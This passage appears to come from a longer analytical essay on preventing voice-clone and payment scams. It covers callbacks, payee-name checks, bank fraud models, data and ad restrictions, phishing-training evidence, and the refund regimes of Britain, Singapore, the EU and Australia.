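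A safer recovery process would ask for a second key the customer registered earlier, or send a code to an address already on file. It could also alert the customer through every known channel and wait a day before allowing large payments. These steps are slow and annoying for someone who has really lost a phone, but they don't require the helpdesk to recognise a voice.

### Calling back and asking a second person

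When Fideuram's chairman received a message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, he could have called the chief executive on a number from the bank's own directory. The chief executive would have answered and denied any involvement, however convincing the cloned voice on the other call was.

The callback number has to come from the company's own records, because a fraudster will answer a number given in a false message. A callback can still fail if the fraudster has taken over the real person's phone line, or if an employee is too afraid of annoying the boss to make the call. Companies can reduce that fear by requiring a callback for every change of bank details and every large transfer, so that nobody has to justify making the call.

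Second approval is similarly weak when the second person relies on the first person's judgement. If two people each wrongly approve 20 per cent of false requests and judge them independently, only 4 per cent will get past both. At Fideuram, the finance director relied on the chairman's judgement, and would have added protection only by checking with Intesa himself.

No published trial seems to compare payments with and without callbacks. Support for callbacks comes from individual cases and from the fact that they test something the fraudster usually does not control. They are also cheap for a company that makes a few large transfers a week, though not for a bank with millions of customers.

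Singapore's big retail banks offer something similar to all their customers. When a bank calls a customer, its app displays a notice at the start of the call. If someone claiming to be from the bank calls and no notice appears, the customer has good reason to hang up, even if the caller sounds exactly like their usual adviser. The police have not published figures that isolate the effect of these notices.

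### Name checks, delays and holds

A payee-name check compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the Bank of Portugal's service checked 404 million payments in its first year.

Britain's longer experience suggests that name checks are not enough. Its largest banking groups have used them since 2020, covering about 90 per cent of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Consumers still lost £460 million to authorised push payment fraud in 2023. A fraudster can tell the victim the real name on the mule account and invent a reason for it, as the Fideuram fraudsters did with a supposed intermediary. In a purchase scam, the victim may have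 the correct account name from the start.

Delays can work even if the fraudster makes no mistakes. New EU rules would let customers set their own payment limits, and a higher limit would take effect only after a delay, set at four hours by default. Customers could shorten or switch off the delay, but that change would also be delayed. A caller who persuades someone to raise a limit would have to keep them convinced throughout the delay, and the victim might use that time to talk to a relative.

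Stopping a payment is also much more effective than trying to recover it afterwards. After Britain introduced compulsory refunds, the banks that sent the money recovered only 16 per cent of the value of eligible claims. One British payment firm told Frontier Economics that, after it began holding risky payments, its losses were about half what it had forecast. But the firm introduced new warnings and better monitoring at the same time, and its own forecast is a weak basis for comparison, so this does not show how much the holds reduced losses.

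A bank needs a way to choose which payments to hold. About one payment in 2,500 is fraudulent, so holding them all would delay almost 2,500 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

### How banks' behaviour models flag payments

Banks make this choice with models built like the response models described at the beginning, but trained on past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Revolut uses one model for both jobs.

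Suppose a customer usually pays between £40 and £200 to the same dozen people. One afternoon she moves her savings into her current account, raises her limit and sends £8,000 to an account she has never paid before. Each step may be innocent by itself, but the combination is unusual for her, so the model gives the payment a high score. The model doesn't analyse the phone call that persuaded her to pay, so even a perfect imitation of her son's voice does not lower the score.

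Scams of this kind are still harder to recognise than stolen-card fraud. The customer uses her own phone in her usual location and passes every login check, which removes some of the best evidence that a criminal is involved. An experienced fraudster can also ask for several small payments, and Frontier Economics found signs that this had become more common in Britain.

Banks seldom publish both the detection rate and the false alarm rate of these models. *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction Using Automated Feature Engineering* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) is a partial exception. When tested on about 1.85 million card transactions from a large bank, a model with much richer information about each customer's past behaviour produced 54 per cent fewer false alarms than a traditional one.

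A reduction of that size would raise the share of correct flags from 3.5 to 7.3 per cent in the earlier example, where a detector catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine payments. The detector would still flag 13 honest customers for every victim.

A recent operation in Singapore had better results. Fintech News Singapore reports that police and five banks sent warnings to more than 3,300 customers in May and June 2026 and helped stop more than 600 scam attempts worth over S$38 million, or roughly one attempt for every five or six people warned. The police contributed their own intelligence, so the result does not measure the banks' models alone, and nobody knows how many victims received no warning. The operation prevented S$38 million in losses only if the victims would otherwise have paid.

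British banks told Frontier Economics that in riskier cases, specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly, which they called "breaking the spell". Singapore has gone further by allowing police, since July 2025, to block a person's transfers if they believe the person is about to pay a scammer. Police had used the power only twice by 21 August 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore, so it seems to be a last resort.

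These models work better when a bank knows more about each customer, which raises a privacy objection because the same records could help its marketing department or a thief. Banks can fairly defend using payment records to stop a payment, since they already hold them and must look for fraud, but that doesn't justify using them to sell loans. Separate access rules for fraud and marketing staff would reduce the risk without weakening detection.

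### Restricting data, advertisements and cloned voices

Limits on selling consumer data could prevent fraud by keeping fraudsters from reaching victims, but the United States has no general federal law against such sales. A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 restricts sales of large sensitive datasets to China, Russia and a few other countries, but not to fraudsters in the United States. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many data brokers like credit bureaus, which may supply reports only for approved purposes, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

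California has gone further by letting residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete the person's data. The system doesn't cover records that a shop or charity collects from its own customers, and it can't recall lists that fraudsters have already bought. Deletion requests might well have shrunk a pooled database like Epsilon's, but a seller like Troy Murray, who supplied lottery scammers, would probably have ignored them. It is too early for evidence of the system's effect on fraud.

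Platforms can also verify advertisers, which works even if nobody recognises the deepfake in an advertisement. *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* (Cavaglieri) cites research that found more than 250 advertisements on Meta's platforms in one month that used deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, to promote an investment scam. The fraudsters spent more than £21,000 on them. If every advertiser had to prove who they were, banned fraudsters would find it harder to return under new names, though they could try stolen identities or hijacked accounts.

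The new EU rules give platforms a financial reason to remove fraudulent content. A platform that knows about such content and fails to remove it will have to compensate banks that have refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The platform becomes liable only after someone has told it about the content, so the rules' effect depends heavily on how quickly banks can report it.

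Singapore already issues binding orders to large platforms. Scam cases on the services its police regulate most closely fell by 14.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, while all scam cases fell by 14.4 per cent. The police see the fall on the regulated services as evidence that such safeguards work, but it was no larger than the fall elsewhere. Cases on one of these services, the marketplace Carousell, rose by 17.1 per cent.

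Developers of voice generators could require proof that a speaker has agreed to have their voice copied, for example by asking them to read out a new sentence. Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard of this kind. Better safeguards would stop casual misuse, but criminals could still use models that run on their own computers.

### Does training people help?

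*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, reports the best trial of phishing training. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Employees who clicked on a link received one of several kinds of training, or none, at random.

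On average, trained employees failed later phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The content of each email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31 per cent clicked on a notice of a supposed change to the holiday policy.

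Most employees spent a minute or less on the training page, which may explain why it achieved so little. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on later emails, although people who finish such lessons may already be more careful. By the end of the trial, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once. A defence that relies on nobody clicking will therefore fail sooner or later, whereas a passkey protects even those who click.

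Trials of deepfake training have measured whether people recognise fakes, but not whether they send money. In the best results, people are still wrong about a third of the time. A more useful trial would teach one group of finance staff to call back on a known number, then send them and an untrained group the same false payment request in a cloned voice. Calling back is a simple habit, so training might improve it more than it improves people's ability to recognise a cloned voice, but this is a guess until someone runs the experiment.

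### Who pays when the fake succeeds

If all these measures fail, the law determines who bears the loss, which affects how hard each company tries to prevent the next one. Suppose holding an honest payment costs a bank £5 in staff time and annoyed customers. By the formula in the previous section, a bank that would bear £50 of a £1,000 scam should hold payments that are more than 9 per cent likely to be fraudulent. If it would bear £500, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

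When a thief makes a payment from a customer's account, banks in the EU already have to refund the customer by the end of the next business day. In the Polish case, the bank refused because it thought the customer had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in October 2026 that the bank had to refund her first. The bank could then try to recover the money from her, but would have to prove her negligence. A bank can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects that the customer committed the fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities.

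The rules differ much more when the customer makes the payment. The table compares what would happen under four systems to someone who pays after hearing a cloned voice.

| | Britain | Singapore | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | December 2024 | 21 months after the law enters into force | Mostly 31 March 2027 |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving banks, half each | The bank or telephone company that failed in its duties, otherwise the customer | The customer's bank | Firms that break the rules; small refunds may be automatic |
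| Cloned voice of a relative | Refund, up to £85,000 | No refund | No refund under the new rule | Depends on whether a firm broke the rules |
| Cloned voice of a bank employee | Refund, up to £85,000 | No refund | Full refund if the call seems to come from the customer's own bank | Depends on whether a firm broke the rules |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing in which a scammer obtains the customer's login details and makes the payment. One of a bank's duties is to block risky actions for 12 hours after a customer activates a new security token. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it pays. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to block a false text message, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

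None of these systems would have helped Arup or Fideuram much. Britain's rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, and excludes international payments. Companies that can lose millions in one transfer have to rely on their own callbacks and approvals.

### What happened to losses in Britain

Under the British rule, the sending bank must normally refund the customer within five business days, and the receiving bank then pays half. The sending bank may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who ignored warnings or were otherwise far too careless, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. The receiving bank's share was the bigger change, because many large banks already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, while a bank that held a mule's account had seldom paid anything.

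Frontier Economics, a consultancy that Britain's payment regulator hired to evaluate the policy, collected data from 23 payment firms. Losses through the country's main instant-payment system were about 21 per cent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. They fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent.

The banks facing the largest potential costs under the new rule changed the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23 per cent. Several firms also told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had persuaded them to invest in better controls.

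This evidence is good but not conclusive. The rule applied to every bank at the same time, so there was no comparable group without it. Firms with unusually high fraud in 2023 would probably have moved closer to the average even without the rule. Fraud controls were also improving for other reasons, and some smaller banks introduced payee-name checks during the same period. But Frontier Economics argues that cheaper AI tools and growing online payments would have increased fraud without the rule, which would make its true benefit larger. That is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

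UK Finance reported more scam claims in 2025, which seems to contradict the fall. But it counts a scam in the year the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it on the day of the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule began. This delay also means the evaluation can't yet show whether investment scams have fallen, and these are the scams where victims most often mention AI in their reports to the FBI.

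Some fraudsters have also moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That £39 million increase would cancel more than half of the £73 million reduction if the rule caused all of it. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule, and much of it is already included in the main estimate.

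### Cost and careless customers

Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026) argue that the British policy pays for fraud without stopping it. An executive at the fraud-detection company BioCatch made a similar point in Crowdfund Insider's *UK APP Reimbursement Rules Help Return Funds to Victims* (2025), citing a 15 per cent rise in this kind of fraud between the first and second quarters of 2025. But British scam losses peak every summer, so comparing spring with winter is not very informative. A comparison with 2023 that allows for the seasons shows a fall.

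Banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. On the least favourable assumptions, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. This range includes likely savings on scams that victims have not yet reported and subtracts all of the rise in international scams. These figures do not count the distress that scams cause victims, and Frontier Economics estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer cases a year.

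Total refunds hardly changed, because losses fell while the share of all losses that banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) gives 88 per cent, or £316 million since the policy began, but excludes losses that banks judged ineligible. A victim's chances also depend on the bank. Individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of losses, although differences in how they keep records explain part of that range.

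There is little sign so far that people take less care because they expect a refund, which is another objection to the policy. Only 24 per cent of British consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and it can't have made the rest careless. Banks rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had been too careless, and 0.5 per cent because they believed the customer had invented the scam.

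Those low rejection rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because banks told the evaluators that carelessness is hard to prove. Some banks also suspected that more claims were false than they could reject. FF News reports a survey in which refunded victims said they had become more vigilant, but they may have overstated their own caution. If awareness of the policy rises, carelessness should be measured again.

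Stricter controls can also delay legitimate payments. In Britain the delays seem to affect mainly cryptocurrency purchases, international transfers and customers whom banks consider vulnerable, and use of instant payments has kept growing. Smaller payment firms may find the costs harder to bear. For one firm, the rise in refunds equalled 2.6 per cent of its revenue.

### Singapore, the EU and Australia

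Scam losses in Singapore fell from a record S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). Losses in the first half of 2026 were 17.9 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier.

The Shared Responsibility Framework started just before this decline but can explain only part of it. In the first half of 2026, losses to scammers posing as government officials fell by S$42.1 million, nearly half of the total reduction of S$89.6 million. Victims of these scams usually hand over the money themselves, so the framework rarely covers them. The police also blocked tens of thousands of phone lines and websites, and restricted suspected money mules' access to new bank accounts and phone lines. Because these measures were introduced together, we can't tell from the figures which worked.

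Scammers adapted in Singapore too. In at least 131 cases in 2025, they persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over, which avoids any check on the receiving account. Losses to business email compromise nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, to S$57.3 million.

The EU's rules have no results yet. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU approved them unanimously. A parliamentary committee approved them on 1 December 2026, and Parliament has scheduled its final vote for 14 December. A customer defrauded by someone posing as their bank will have to report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

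For other scams, much may depend on a broader provision. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a bank without suitable anti-fraud mechanisms will be liable for its customers' losses. Someone who paid after hearing a relative's cloned voice might still have a claim if the bank's controls were poor, but would probably have to argue about what "suitable" means.

Australia has chosen to regulate banks, telephone companies and platforms together. Most of its Scams Prevention Framework takes effect on 31 March 2027, as ASIC explains, and all three kinds of company already have to belong to the same complaints service. Penalties can reach A$50 million per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The framework should put more pressure on platforms than the British rule does, but a victim may first have to show which company failed.

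The Australian government has proposed avoiding that argument for small sums by automatically refunding verified losses below A$3,000. The Australian Banking Association insists in its *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) that the rules must not make the country a more attractive target for scammers. Britain's experience is somewhat reassuring, since losses fell there while refunds became more generous. However, British banks can still reject a careless customer's claim after investigating it, whereas Australia's proposal would skip the full investigation for small claims. A gang could try to exploit this by claiming many invented losses of A$2,900, so the proposal depends heavily on how banks verify that a loss was real.
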